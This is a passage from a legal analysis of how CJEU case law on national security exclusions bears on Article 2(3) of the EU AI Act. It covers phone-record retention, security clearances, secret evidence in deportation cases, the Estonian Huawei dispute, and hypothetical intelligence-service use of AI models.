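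In his non-binding opinion on the case, *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had proposed a slightly sharper test, under which the GDPR excludes only activities whose immediate purpose is national security. An indirect contribution would not be enough. Otherwise, he wrote, one might have to exempt an advertising agency hired by the defence ministry to promote careers in the army.

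He also explained that the exclusion exists because a domestic intelligence service cannot tell terrorism suspects what data it holds on them without ruining the surveillance. A parliamentary inquiry doesn't have this problem, since it normally works in public. This reasoning applies only partly to the AI Act. The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish the details of an intelligence service's software, but a weaker reason not to test whether the software is accurate.

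### Three uses of AI near the line

Suppose a company sells an intelligence service and the police the same model, which searches travel records and messages and ranks people by how likely they are to be planning an attack. The intelligence service's use stays outside the Act. It is unclear whether the police could claim the exclusion too, because the Court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. The 2020 definition also covers punishing such activities, which is what police and prosecutors work towards.

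The best argument against excluding police counterterrorism from the Act is in the Act itself. One exception to its ban on live face recognition lets police use the technology against a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack", which is almost the Court's own wording. If such a threat placed police work outside the Act, the police would not need this exception. The legislators evidently expected police counterterrorism to remain under the Act, at least as a rule. A body like the BVT, a police authority with a national security mission, would have to assess each use separately.

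The source of the data can matter as well. The 2020 ruling, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment* (2020), allows a government to make telecom companies run automated analysis of communications records only while it faces a serious, genuine threat to national security. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision. Police looking for ordinary criminals could not supply the model with data this way.

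Face recognition at a protest is easier to classify. A march against a pension reform may end with burned cars and injured officers, which fits the Court's phrase about serious tensions and disturbances. Police who scan the crowd are protecting public security and need one of the Act's exceptions. An intelligence service that scans the same crowd is not exempt simply because it is an intelligence service, since the test in the Austrian judgment is the activity. It would have to show that it was looking for something that could destabilise the state, such as an armed group that planned to use the march to storm the parliament. Wanting to know who attends protests would not be enough. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, so a service that failed this test would probably have to follow the rules for police.

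Border surveillance normally falls under the Act. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes Swedish tests of face recognition at some borders, software to profile travellers to the EU, and a tool that helps identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak. These tools serve immigration control, and a person who crosses a border without permission does not destabilise the country.

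Governments have a better argument for the exclusion when a hostile state is behind the crossings. In 2021, Poland, Lithuania and Latvia accused Belarus of organising crossings to put pressure on the EU. A drone used to watch Belarusian soldiers near the border serves defence or national security. If its software also picks out migrants for border guards to stop, the system no longer serves an excluded purpose exclusively, even if the neighbouring government is hostile.

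### Classifying a system before any threat exists

The Court developed the threat test for judges reviewing a particular government order. By then the government can name the threat, produce evidence and say how long the order will last. A company with a new product has none of this information, a timing problem that Vogiatzoglou raises. A licence may also run for ten years even if the threat that prompted the purchase passes in six months.

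This problem is smaller if Article 2(3) of the AI Act is read in line with the Court's GDPR cases. In the 2020 and 2022 judgments, the Court required a concrete threat because it was deciding whether a government could justify keeping the whole population's data. When it decided whether the GDPR applied at all, it asked only whether the activity was intended to safeguard national security. The GDPR cases are the closer model because Article 2(3) also concerns whether a law applies and refers to purposes. On that reading, a company must show that it designed and sold the system only for work such as counter-espionage or the detection of terrorist plots, but it need not predict a threat.

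This reading also suits intelligence services, which spend much of their time looking for threats that nobody has identified. But it removes the requirement of concrete circumstances, which was one of the few things separating national security from public security. A government could describe almost any tool for monitoring political groups as a way to find future threats to the constitution. The company selling the tool would find it hard to dispute that description and would have little commercial reason to do so.

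### The fear that states will stretch the label

Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to be eager to extend national security to public security or border management, and she cites the Pegasus scandal as a bad precedent. Pegasus is spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that can read the messages on a phone and switch on its microphone. In 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that it had infected the phones of Hungarian investigative journalists, among many others. Hungary's data protection authority investigated and concluded in January 2022 that the surveillance was lawful and served national security. In May 2023 the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware called for a common legal definition of national security as a ground for surveillance.

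It is hard to see how investigative reporting could destabilise a country in the sense of the 2020 definition, but the Hungarian authority was judging the surveillance by Hungarian law. The case is limited evidence about AI, because Pegasus is a tool for breaking into phones and the case predates the AI Act. It does show that a government can invoke national security to justify surveillance of journalists and that a national regulator may accept the explanation.

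The usual reply is that the Court interprets security exceptions strictly, and its record supports this. It rejected the broad reading of the GDPR's exclusion in all three cases, and in 2022 it held that even the most serious crimes do not count as national security matters. Karen Mc Cullagh (2024), in *Case C-33/22 Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde confirms that the GDPR has general application*, takes the Austrian judgment to mean that the GDPR applies to all processing of personal data not covered by one of its listed exemptions.

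Still, the three cases concerned penalty points, judges' memberships and a parliamentary inquiry. None was borderline, and none required the Court to tell a government that its own security service was wrong about a threat. A strict reading also had limited consequences for states under the GDPR, because a state that loses the argument about the exclusion can still restrict data rights by law on national security grounds. The AI Act has narrower exceptions, such as a non-public register for police systems and emergency permission to use a system before its assessment is complete. A government could argue that a strict reading would hamper its intelligence services far more under the AI Act. Statewatch nonetheless thinks that the Act's exemption conflicts with existing case law, and expects a good deal of litigation.

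Litigation is slow. WK gave evidence in September 2018, and the Court ruled in January 2024. In the meantime, national parliaments reached their own conclusions. Mc Cullagh cites a survey of 40 parliamentary chambers, taken soon after the GDPR took effect, in which 67% thought it applied to their work and 21% thought it did not. WK could complain because he found his name on a public website. A person wrongly flagged by an intelligence service's software will rarely find out, and so will rarely be able to bring a case.

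## When EU law still binds a national security measure

A government activity can meet the Court's definition of national security and still be subject to EU law. In the cases about penalty points, Polish judges and the Austrian parliament, the Court had to decide whether an activity was national security work. In other cases, the government clearly had a security purpose, and the dispute was about how far that purpose exempted it from EU law.

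The Court of Justice's usual position is that the mere fact that a state acted to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Elif Biber's *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, published by MediaLaws, quotes this wording from a 2024 judgment. Under the national security clause, each state decides what its security requires. But when it acts in a field that EU law regulates, such as telecoms or employment, it must follow the rules of that field unless those rules exclude security work. Whether EU law binds a measure therefore depends largely on how the relevant law words its exclusion and on what the state is doing.

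### Phone records

In October 2020 the Court decided two cases about phone and internet records on the same day. *Privacy International* concerned a 1984 British law that let ministers direct telecoms companies to send communications records in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what anyone had said. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned the French and Belgian record-keeping laws and a French power to make companies run automated searches on their networks for signs of terrorism.

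Several governments argued that EU law did not apply. The EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications excludes activities concerning public security, defence and state security, and the agencies wanted the records for those purposes. The governments also had a precedent. In 2006 the Court had held that the EU's 1995 data protection directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to US border authorities. The airlines were private companies that had collected the data to sell tickets, but the Court reasoned that the transfers served public security.

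The Court distinguished the airline case by the wording of the two directives. The 1995 directive had excluded security-related processing no matter who did it, but the Court held that the scope of the 2002 directive depends on who processes the data. The 2002 directive covers everything a telecoms company does with its customers' data, including what a government orders it to do. The Court also pointed out that this directive lets states limit the confidentiality of communications for national security, under certain conditions. Those conditions would have no purpose if every national security measure were outside the directive.

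After finding that EU law applied, the Court ruled against much of what the governments were doing. According to the CJEU's *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020), a press summary of both cases, a state may not make companies hand over or keep everyone's traffic and location data as a general practice, even to safeguard national security. A state facing a serious threat may order companies to keep the data for a limited time, but this exception did not justify the British practice of passing everyone's records to the agencies.

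The Court held that the 2002 directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications directly, without making a company process any data. The state still has to respect its own constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. EU telecoms privacy law therefore does not cover an agency that picks up radio signals with its own aerials, but it does cover one that orders an operator to copy the same conversations. The distinction makes little difference to the people talking, and it makes sense only because the directive mainly regulates companies.

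### Soldiers' working time

The next important case, *B.K. v Slovenia* (2021), concerned a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army who performed uninterrupted guard duty for seven days a month between February 2014 and July 2015. He had to stay at the barracks throughout, sometimes on watch and sometimes only on call. The defence ministry counted eight hours of each day as working time and paid a stand-by allowance of 20% of his basic salary for the rest. B.K. claimed overtime pay for those hours, and the Slovenian Supreme Court asked whether the EU's working time directive applied to a soldier's security work in peacetime.

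According to the CJEU's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021), the Court accepted that armies exist to defend territory and national security, which are essential functions that the EU must respect, but not that everything about running an army is therefore outside EU law. The Working Time Directive applies to soldiers as workers and generally covers their administrative, maintenance, repair, health, public order and prosecution work. It does not cover that work when soldiers do it as part of a military operation or during the preparation immediately before one.

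According to the ruling, as reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021), the directive does not apply to a soldier's security work during initial or operational training or an actual military operation. It also does not apply to work so particular that the army cannot rotate staff, or to the response to exceptional events where full compliance would endanger the community. Nor does it apply where a rota would inevitably harm actual military operations. The Court allowed for differences between countries, since a state's international commitments, conflicts and geopolitical position affect how it has to run its army.

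The Court left the Slovenian judges to decide whether B.K.'s guard duty fell into one of these categories. If it did not, his time on call at the barracks would normally count as working time. Slovenia could still pay those hours at a lower rate than active duty, so B.K. could win on working time and still not get the overtime.

### Security clearances

In *Protectus* (2024), the CJEU held that EU law covered only one of two security authorisations that a Slovak company lost in a single decision. Slovakia's National Security Authority had cleared the company in September 2018 to see information that Slovakia classified as top secret, and two months later gave it a certificate for EU information classified as secret.

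The authority then received reports that prosecutors or police were investigating the company or members of its board, that it had paid "unusual sums" to other companies under investigation, and that it might have bid in the same tenders as a firm under common control. The authority also held classified evidence. In August 2020 it revoked the company's clearance, and the company lost its EU certificate as a result. A parliamentary committee rejected the company's appeal, partly on the basis of documents that neither the company nor its lawyer had seen. During the later court case, the authority let the lawyer read two classified documents and withheld the rest to protect its sources.

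The company relied on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees a fair trial but binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The Court held that Slovakia was not implementing EU law when it withdrew the national clearance, because EU law does not regulate access to a member state's own secrets. It held that Slovakia was implementing EU law when it withdrew the certificate, because a Council decision sets rules for companies that handle EU secrets. The Charter therefore applied only to the withdrawal of the certificate, although Slovakia had withdrawn both in a single decision and on the same evidence.

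For that half, the Court let the authority withhold classified evidence as long as the reviewing judges saw all of it, limited the secrecy to what was strictly necessary and made sure that the company learned the essence of the grounds. If the authority withheld more than it could justify, the judges did not have to release the documents, but they had to decide the case on the evidence that the company had been able to answer. According to the CJEU's press summary, EU law did not require the judges to check whether the authority had classified the information lawfully.

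The judgment shows that the Court's formula depends on first finding an applicable EU rule. National security did not exempt Slovakia from the Charter, but the Charter could apply only where another EU rule already did.

### Secret evidence in immigration cases

In July 2026 the Court applied similar reasoning to PQ, a former footballer who came to Hungary in 2005 to play professionally. He lives there with his Hungarian partner and their two Hungarian children, and he applied for a settlement permit in 2020. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-26/25* (2026), the press summary of the case known as *Bukla*, Hungary's Constitutional Protection Office concluded from confidential information that he was a threat to national security, but gave no reasons. The immigration police had to follow its opinion, so they refused the permit. They later ordered him to leave, on the office's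 proposal, and banned him from returning for ten years. Neither PQ nor the immigration police saw the information.

EU law applied because the children are EU citizens, and deporting a parent on whom they depend could force them to leave the EU too. The Court held that Hungary could not make the immigration authority deport someone in PQ's position solely because a security agency had issued a binding opinion without reasons. The authority must be able to examine the person's circumstances and decide whether deportation is proportionate. The person must also learn the essence of the grounds and be able to use it in court.

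Hungary had offered, as a substitute, a public prosecutor who could read the secret file but could not tell the person anything about it. The Court found this insufficient. It again declined to require judges to check the classification or open the file, but said they must be able to draw conclusions from an agency's refusal to explain itself and to judge the decision only on the grounds and evidence given to them.

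Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, traces the long dispute behind the ruling. She is a participant in it, as a lawyer at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that has worked on such cases for seven years. The Court first required states to disclose the essence of the grounds in 2013, in *ZZ*, a case about the free movement of EU citizens. Hungarian authorities refused to apply that standard to other foreigners, but the Court extended it to asylum cases in 2022 and to foreign parents of EU citizens in 2024. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, responded in 2025 by introducing the prosecutor.

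Her account also suggests that agencies sometimes drop weak allegations when they have to disclose their grounds. After the 2022 judgment, Hungarian courts ordered new procedures in which the agencies had to disclose the essence of those grounds. In several cases the agencies instead issued a new opinion that the person was no longer a risk. In others they disclosed almost nothing, such as one sentence naming the article of the criminal code that the person had supposedly violated. Some of the dropped cases may have involved real threats and sources worth protecting, and an outsider cannot tell how many.

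### Huawei equipment in Estonia

The Court has not yet ruled on how far these principles limit a state that bans a supplier's technology. Elisa Eesti, one of Estonia's three national mobile operators, uses Huawei equipment in its radio network, which connects phones to base stations, and Ericsson and Nokia equipment in its core network (Just Security, *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*). Estonian law forbids telecoms equipment that endangers national security, and in 2022 the company applied for permission to use Huawei's. After consulting the government's cybersecurity council, the regulator issued a temporary permit, so Elisa Eesti would eventually have to remove the equipment.

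Estonia assesses suppliers against twelve criteria, including whether the supplier's home country respects democratic principles, whether it has carried out cyberattacks on EU states, and whether it can control the supplier without independent judicial oversight. Elisa Eesti argued that the authorities had not shown a concrete risk or how likely it was to occur.

In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposed that member states may in principle exclude equipment because of who made it. According to the CJEU's press summary, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), her conditions are that a court must be able to review the decision and its proportionality, and that the authorities cannot rely on general suspicion. They must assess how the operator will use the equipment and the risks of that use. Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures*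 (2026) quotes her as requiring a risk that is "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious".

Ćapeta's reason for applying EU law is fairly specific to telecoms. The European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms law, requires states to keep networks secure. A national rule about network equipment therefore falls within the code, and the requirement to obtain permission restricts the freedom to provide telecoms services, which the code protects. Estonia can justify the restriction on security grounds. MediaLaws reports that she also thinks Estonia should have notified the Commission of the rule, but that the failure to notify does not invalidate the rule.

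In her view, national judges should check whether the authorities have given reasonable explanations, using special procedures for secret material where necessary. EU judges should not assess the danger from Huawei themselves, because that takes deep technical, political and security knowledge. The authorities could draw on EU risk assessments, including non-binding ones that treat Huawei as a higher-risk supplier.

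Elisa Eesti would normally get no compensation, because in Ćapeta's view the ban limits the use of its property without taking the property away. It could get some if the burden was disproportionate, which depends partly on how much time it had to adapt and whether a careful operator would have foreseen the ban.

Just Security summarises the opinion as finding that Estonia could lawfully make the company remove the equipment. That goes slightly too far, because the Tallinn court still has to decide whether the Estonian assessment was specific enough. According to Just Security, Estonia's main reason was that Huawei had made every component, which might not satisfy the opinion's test without some analysis of what the components do. The Court had not given judgment by early December 2026.

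### Firms shut out of public tenders

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lithuania passed a law that lets public buyers exclude companies and bids on national security grounds. A buyer of cars excluded Autovici because of its links to foreign entities that the authorities considered a threat. Skinest Baltija lost a chance to supply railway equipment for similar reasons, and partly because two 2018 government decrees had barred the railway company from dealing with it in earlier contracts. Lithuania's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this.

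In his opinion of 8 September 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi regards the Lithuanian security grounds as separate from the grounds for exclusion in the EU's procurement directives, so the directives do not govern them (CJEU, *Conclusions de l'avocat général à la Cour*, 2026). In his view, EU law still requires a state to respect proportionality and fundamental rights when its security measures affect public procurement.

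The security body must therefore assess each company individually and give reasons for its decision, which a judge can review. Its evidence must be recent enough to reflect a current threat and relevant to the contract. For example, a company that might be dangerous as a supplier of railway signalling is not automatically dangerous as a supplier of office chairs. Decrees from 2018 would presumably need newer evidence.

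Biondi would let the security body bind other authorities with its opinions. This does not conflict with *Bukla*, because the Hungarian agency in that case gave no reasons and left nobody able to weigh the individual circumstances. He largely follows the earlier judgments on secrecy. The company must learn at least the substance of the decision but has no right to classified details, while the judge must see everything. The Court's judges began deliberating after Biondi delivered his opinion.

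### Two tests

The Court has not given a general rule for these cases, but two questions explain most of the results. The first, which can be called the private-party test, is whether the state places obligations or restrictions on private parties. The second, the activity test, is whether the activity itself is operational, meaning that ordinary rules would interfere with the security work.

The private-party test comes from the phone records cases, but the Court has applied the same idea elsewhere. In June 2026 the Grand Chamber, which decides the Court's most important cases, ruled on a challenge by the French company Coyote System to a French scheme to stop navigation services from passing on drivers' reports of police checks. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the authorities could impose a ban for a limited time and in a limited area, for example around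 a criminal investigation. The Court found that the scheme came under the EU's e-commerce directive, despite its security purpose, because it regulated how an online service operates. The ban could well be proportionate, but before imposing it on a provider from another member state, France would normally have to ask that state to act first, and notify both that state and the Commission.

A measure can fall under EU law without burdening any private party. In the cases on the Slovenian army and the Austrian parliamentary committee that published a police officer's name, a public body was dealing with its own staff or documents, so the Court looked at the activity.

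EU law does not always apply when a private company is ordered to act. It did not apply in the 2006 airline case, because the 1995 directive excluded security work regardless of who carried it out. The exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act is closer to that directive's than to the 2002 directive's, since it applies regardless of the type of entity. Whether the treaties allowed the legislators to write it so broadly is a separate question.

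The activity test comes from a directive on working hours, so applying it to software involves some guesswork. By analogy with the Slovenian case, a program that plans artillery fire would be operational, and a program that schedules vehicle repairs at a barracks would not. The Court's remark about preparation complicates this, because the repair program might count as operational for the few weeks in which a unit prepares to deploy, then stop counting once the operation ends. An officer can easily rewrite a duty roster when its status changes, but the test suits software badly because developers cannot add documentation and testing to a finished system each time the rules apply again.

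### An intelligence service that builds its own model

Suppose an intelligence service trains a language model on messages it intercepted with its own equipment, then runs the model on its own computers to look for foreign spies. No company has to do anything, and counter-espionage is clearly operational intelligence work, so the telecoms privacy directive, the GDPR and the AI Act do not apply. The service must still follow national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

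The result changes if the service gets its training data by ordering phone companies to send it everyone's records. That order is very close to the British practice of 2020, and EU law forbids it. The training itself would still fall outside EU law, and the Court has not said whether a service must delete a model trained on unlawfully collected data. The nearest guidance is in *La Quadrature du Net*, where the Court told criminal courts to disregard information from unlawful mass retention if the accused cannot comment on it effectively, it comes from a field the judges do not know, and it is likely to sway the verdict. The output of a secret model could easily meet all three conditions.

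When an intelligence service buys location data from a commercial broker, no order compels the broker to hand it over. The broker must still follow the GDPR when it collects and sells the data, so EU law may prevent the sale.

If the service also uses the same model for office work, such as ranking applicants for a canteen job, the GDPR applies to that work under the reasoning in the Austrian case.

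Decisions based on the model's output can also fall under EU law. Suppose the model flags a foreigner whose children are EU citizens, and the service sends the immigration authority a one-line warning. Under *Bukla*, the authority cannot deport him on that basis alone, and he must be told the essence of the grounds. If the service knows only that its model produced a high score, it has no grounds to summarise. It would have to find reasons that a person can understand, or the judges would have to decide the case without its warning. These protections apply only when the service's opinion leads to a decision in a field that EU law regulates, so they do not cover someone whom the service merely watches.

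### A service that compels a cloud company

Now suppose a new law lets the service order a cloud company to run the model over its customers' emails and files and report any matches. The service and the model are the same, but EU law applies because the company now has to process its customers' data on the state's orders.

The 2002 directive governs emails, while the GDPR supplies most of the rules for stored files. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also held that the GDPR prevents a state from making hosting companies keep personal data about all their users indiscriminately. The closest precedent for running the model is the French system of automated searches, which the Court allowed only during a serious threat and under independent review.

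The Court also set conditions for the search itself that resemble parts of the AI Act. The models and criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the authorities must re-examine them regularly to keep them reliable and up to date. A human must check each match individually before anyone takes a measure against the person concerned. These conditions predate the AI Act by years, and because they come from privacy law, the exclusion in Article 2(3) does not remove them.

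The French searches covered only records of communications. Using a language model to read emails intrudes much further, so the Court would probably be stricter. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about data transfers to the United States, it held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. Under that ruling, even a serious threat might not justify scanning everyone's messages, although the state could still order a search of particular suspects' accounts.

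The *Coyote System* judgment raises a further problem if the cloud company is established in another member state. In that case, France would have had to notify the provider's home country and the Commission of its ban on reporting police checks. An intelligence service would not want to disclose a secret order in this way. The e-commerce directive leaves data protection questions to other EU laws, so it is unclear whether this notification procedure would apply here.

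A government might try to stay outside EU law by demanding a room in the company's data centre, where the service's own staff would copy the traffic. This would probably not work, because the Court has treated giving an authority access to data as processing by the company. The service could instead rent servers under an ordinary contract and run the model on data that it already has. The company would then be under no compulsion, and in much the same position as the contractor in the Commission's face recognition example, whose work for an intelligence agency is outside the AI Act. Its position under the GDPR is less certain, since the Court has described the GDPR's exclusion in terms of what state authorities do, and the company is not a state authority.

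The AI Act still does not apply as long as the system is used only for national security. The company would have to consider privacy law but not the Act's rules on documentation or risk management.

The private-party test also creates an odd incentive, because an agency that secretly taps a cable faces fewer EU rules than one that serves an order on the operator, even though the order leaves a document a judge can examine. Large intelligence services can do more of the work themselves, while small ones depend on companies, so the Court's rules probably constrain small states more.

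### The governments' objection

Many governments think the Court is taking back a power that the treaties reserved to them. The Lisbon Treaty's drafters deliberately added the words "sole responsibility" to the national security clause. These governments argue that responsibility is shared if the Court decides whether a security measure is proportionate. To decide that, the Court must judge whether a milder measure would have worked, which depends on threats and capabilities that ministers and security services are better placed to assess.

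The 2020 judgments are the governments' best example. Besides requiring France to explain its measures, the Court specified which data a company could keep, for how long and for what purpose, although legislators had never agreed such rules.

France took the argument to its highest administrative court, the Council of State, and asked it to find that the Court had exceeded its powers. In April 2021 the Council of State declined, but it held that it would not apply EU law in a way that deprived constitutional requirements such as national security of effective protection. It then found the threat to France serious enough to justify keeping everyone's records, as long as the government reviewed the threat regularly. The government therefore kept the part of its system it cared about most, within the exception the Court had left open.

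The Estonian case, which concerns one mobile operator's base stations, has revived the dispute. MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026) reports that the Danish Ministry for Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness warned the case could affect Denmark's telecoms security law and national risk assessments. According to Just Security, Czechia, Denmark, France, Italy, Finland, Spain and Sweden submitted observations to the Court.

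The Court's defenders can answer that a member state's power to decide can still be subject to other law. Member states run their own courts and criminal justice systems, for example, but EU law limits how they do it. The Court has long taken the same approach to armies. In 1999 it applied EU equal treatment rules to the case of an army cook whom the Royal Marines had refused because she was a woman, although it accepted that the refusal could be justified. In 2000 it ruled against Germany's ban on women in almost all military posts involving weapons. But in 2003 it found that Germany's male-only conscription was outside EU law, because it was a choice about how to organise the country's defence.

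The newer cases also leave the assessment of threats largely to governments. Ćapeta would let Estonia decide that Huawei is dangerous, and Biondi would let Lithuania decide which foreign connections are dangerous. Both would require a reasoned decision about the particular equipment or company, and a judge who can check it. A government that has done its work properly should be able to meet that standard, though doing so would take time and mean giving up some secrecy.

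The objection is therefore much stronger against the phone records judgments than against *Bukla*. A rule about which data a service may collect limits what it can find out, but a duty to tell a footballer roughly why he must leave the country limits very little, and the state can still protect its source by giving up the deportation. There are hard cases in between. If only one informant could have reported a suspect, for example, even a summary would identify the source.

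The Tallinn court has asked whether restrictions on telecoms equipment for national security reasons are a matter for the member states alone. Ćapeta proposes that they are not. If the Court follows her, it could rely on the narrow ground that EU telecoms law already requires secure networks. Governments could then argue that the judgment has little bearing on fields where the EU has made no security rules.

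## Whether the treaties required an exclusion this wide

In the cases on phone records, soldiers' hours and security clearances, the Court had to interpret existing laws, whereas Parliament and the Council could choose their own words when they wrote the AI Act. The governments that wanted the exclusion thought the treaties left little choice, because they already kept the EU out of national security. If so, only a treaty change could narrow Article 2(3); otherwise, the exclusion is a political decision that a later majority can reverse.

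### The argument for necessity

No government set out the whole argument in one place, but their comments of 2021 and the Act's preamble contain its parts:

1. The EU may legislate only where the treaties give it the power.
2. The national security clause leaves national security to each member state alone.
3. A product law covering AI for armies or intelligence services would regulate national security, even if its duties fell on the companies that supply them.
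4. Parliament and the Council therefore had to exclude these systems, whoever makes, sells or uses them.

The EU has only the powers that the treaties confer on it. The AI Act rests mainly on one of these, the internal market power in Article 114, and the dispute is about whether that power stops when the customer is an intelligence service. An internal market law must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, and in 2000 the Court annulled a directive banning tobacco advertising on that ground. Branka Marušić argues in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that legislators now use the article to build a regulated market that protects public interests, especially fundamental rights, as well as to open markets.

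In 2003, in a case about Austrian public salaries, the Court held that an internal market law need not have a link with trade in every situation it covers. Article 114 may therefore be a basis for regulating a program that an intelligence service writes for itself, even though the program never reaches a market.

National security belongs to the states alone, but the Court held in paragraph 99 of *La Quadrature du Net* that a national security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Constantino and van der Linden cite this paragraph to conclude that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security or defence. They are right, but the paragraph does not show that every EU rule would be compatible with the treaty's national security clause. The EU must still respect essential state functions, which is why the Court did not apply the working time rules to military operations.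 A regulation on how an intelligence service runs its agents would surely be struck down.

### Would duties on suppliers intrude?

The claim that a product law would regulate national security is doubtful when the law applies to private suppliers, because the EU already regulates them in other defence matters. A 2009 directive, based on what is now Article 114, sets common rules for the licences that arms makers need to send defence products from one member state to another. In 2023 Parliament and the Council based a regulation to increase ammunition production on Article 114 and the EU's industrial policy power. Stanford Law School's *The EU Space Act* (2026), an article on a proposed law for satellites and other space activities, describes Article 114 as covering certain military matters.

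EU product laws also differ in which military and security products they exclude. The 2006 directive on machinery excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers the security of connected products, excludes those "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence, so a standard router stays covered when an army buys it. The proposed Space Act excludes space objects used exclusively for defence or national security. It also adds a general reservation for the member states' responsibilities, and Stanford Law School argues for removing that reservation. If the treaties dictated the width of the exclusion, it should be roughly the same in all these laws.

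Governments could reply that all these laws make some allowance for national security or the military, which suggests that legislators have long understood the limits of their powers. But the machinery directive also excludes police equipment, which the EU is generally thought to have the power to regulate, so an exclusion does not by itself show that the treaties required it.

How much the AI Act would interfere with intelligence work depends on the duty it imposes. If a company had to measure the error rate of its image recognition before selling it to an intelligence service, the service would lose a little time and might get a better product. Letting a regulator inspect the training data could reveal what the service is looking for. Telling people that a system had helped to make a decision about them could ruin an investigation, and a ban would remove the capability. The governments'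 claim is convincing for inspections, notices and bans, but weak for testing.

Parliament and the Council could also have protected intelligence services' secrets with an arrangement the Act gives police, immigration and asylum authorities. When these authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, Article 78 lets them keep the technical documentation on their premises, where only inspectors with security clearance may read it.

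Dutch law suggests that such duties are workable. Constantino and van der Linden report that the Dutch intelligence services act of 2017 already requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models, duties that resemble the AI Act's requirements for civilian systems. The Dutch example is also an argument for leaving the matter to member states with laws of this kind, but they doubt that this would work for states whose services have a questionable record.

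The preamble suggests that the exclusion was at least partly a choice. In recital 24, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the legislators cite the national security clause but also call international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. For national security, they also cite the operational needs of the work and the existence of national rules. They would not have needed to compare legal frameworks if they had believed that the treaties left them no option.

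The treaties probably required Parliament and the Council to exclude AI that armies use in operations and much of what intelligence services build for secret work, but they did not require lawmakers to exempt commercial suppliers from every duty.

### The passenger data ruling

The best precedent for the governments is *Parliament v Council* (2006), the airline case that the Court later distinguished in its phone records judgments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines to give its border authorities access to passenger records. The Commission declared that the Americans protected the data adequately, and the Council approved an agreement with the United States under what is now Article 114. The European Parliament challenged both decisions, and the Court annulled them. On a quick reading, the judgment means that the internal market power cannot support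 rules on what companies do for public security.

The Court reasoned more narrowly, relying on the security exclusion in the 1995 data protection directive, which covered the airlines' transfers. The agreement concerned the same transfers, so the internal market article, read together with the directive, could not support it either. The limit came from wording the legislators had chosen, and the Court did not hold that the treaties required that wording.

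In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court kept the 2006 ruling but limited it to the 1995 directive, whose exclusion applied no matter who processed the data. It added that its reading of the 2002 telecoms directive was consistent with the GDPR, which had replaced the 1995 directive and exempts crime prevention only when competent authorities process the data. Legislators had therefore written some exclusions that depend on who processes the data and others that do not, and the Court had given effect to both. This weakens the governments' claim that the treaties required an exclusion as wide as Article 2(3), and also the critics' claim that Article 2(3) is unlawful.

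### The argument that the exclusion goes too far

Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, argues that extending the exclusion to private entities contradicts the Court's case law. She reads *La Quadrature du Net* to mean that only purely governmental activity can escape EU law on national security grounds, and that a measure imposing duties on companies in a field of EU law cannot. She concludes that the Court's case law overrides the AI Act because she regards it as part of primary law, which consists chiefly of the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights and ranks above legislation.

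Her point about rank is only partly right, because an interpretation has the rank of the text that the Court interprets. The Court was interpreting a treaty when it explained the national security clause, so no regulation can change the result. But it was interpreting the 2002 directive when it held that telecoms companies remain covered even when they act on government orders. Parliament and the Council were free to write a different rule in a different law, and they did so in the AI Act with the phrase "regardless of the type of entity". Article 114 lets the EU harmonise product rules but does not oblige it to harmonise all of them.

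The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law made a related argument against the Council's draft. It said the AI Act would only set minimum standards to ensure that systems are accurate, robust and secure and work as specified, and would not regulate security policy. It also cited the EU's shared powers over freedom, security and justice, and the Hague and Stockholm programmes, in which the EU's heads of state and government had called for more joint work on security.

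These points show that the EU could have done more, but not that it had to. The two programmes were political plans for 2005 to 2014 and conferred no powers. In the treaty's part on freedom, security and justice, Article 72 separately preserves the states' responsibility for law and order and internal security.

The group's draft of Article 2(3) would have limited the national security exemption to systems "used exclusively by Member States", so their suppliers would have remained covered. Its military exemption, like the one in the Commission's 2021 recital, would have covered only operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. That military exemption is probably narrower than the treaties allow, because the AI Act would have applied to the targeting software of a national army defending its own territory, where the governments' argument is most convincing.

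After Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the group listed the blanket exemption among five fundamental flaws, along with limited redress for individuals and weak impact assessments, Computer Weekly reported. This is a criticism of policy that would apply even if the exclusion were lawful.

### Is Article 2(3) invalid?

The Court could strike down the exclusion only if it broke a higher-ranking rule. A claimant could not plead lack of competence, because legislators do not exceed their powers by regulating less than those powers allow. The remaining grounds are the Charter and general principles such as equal treatment.

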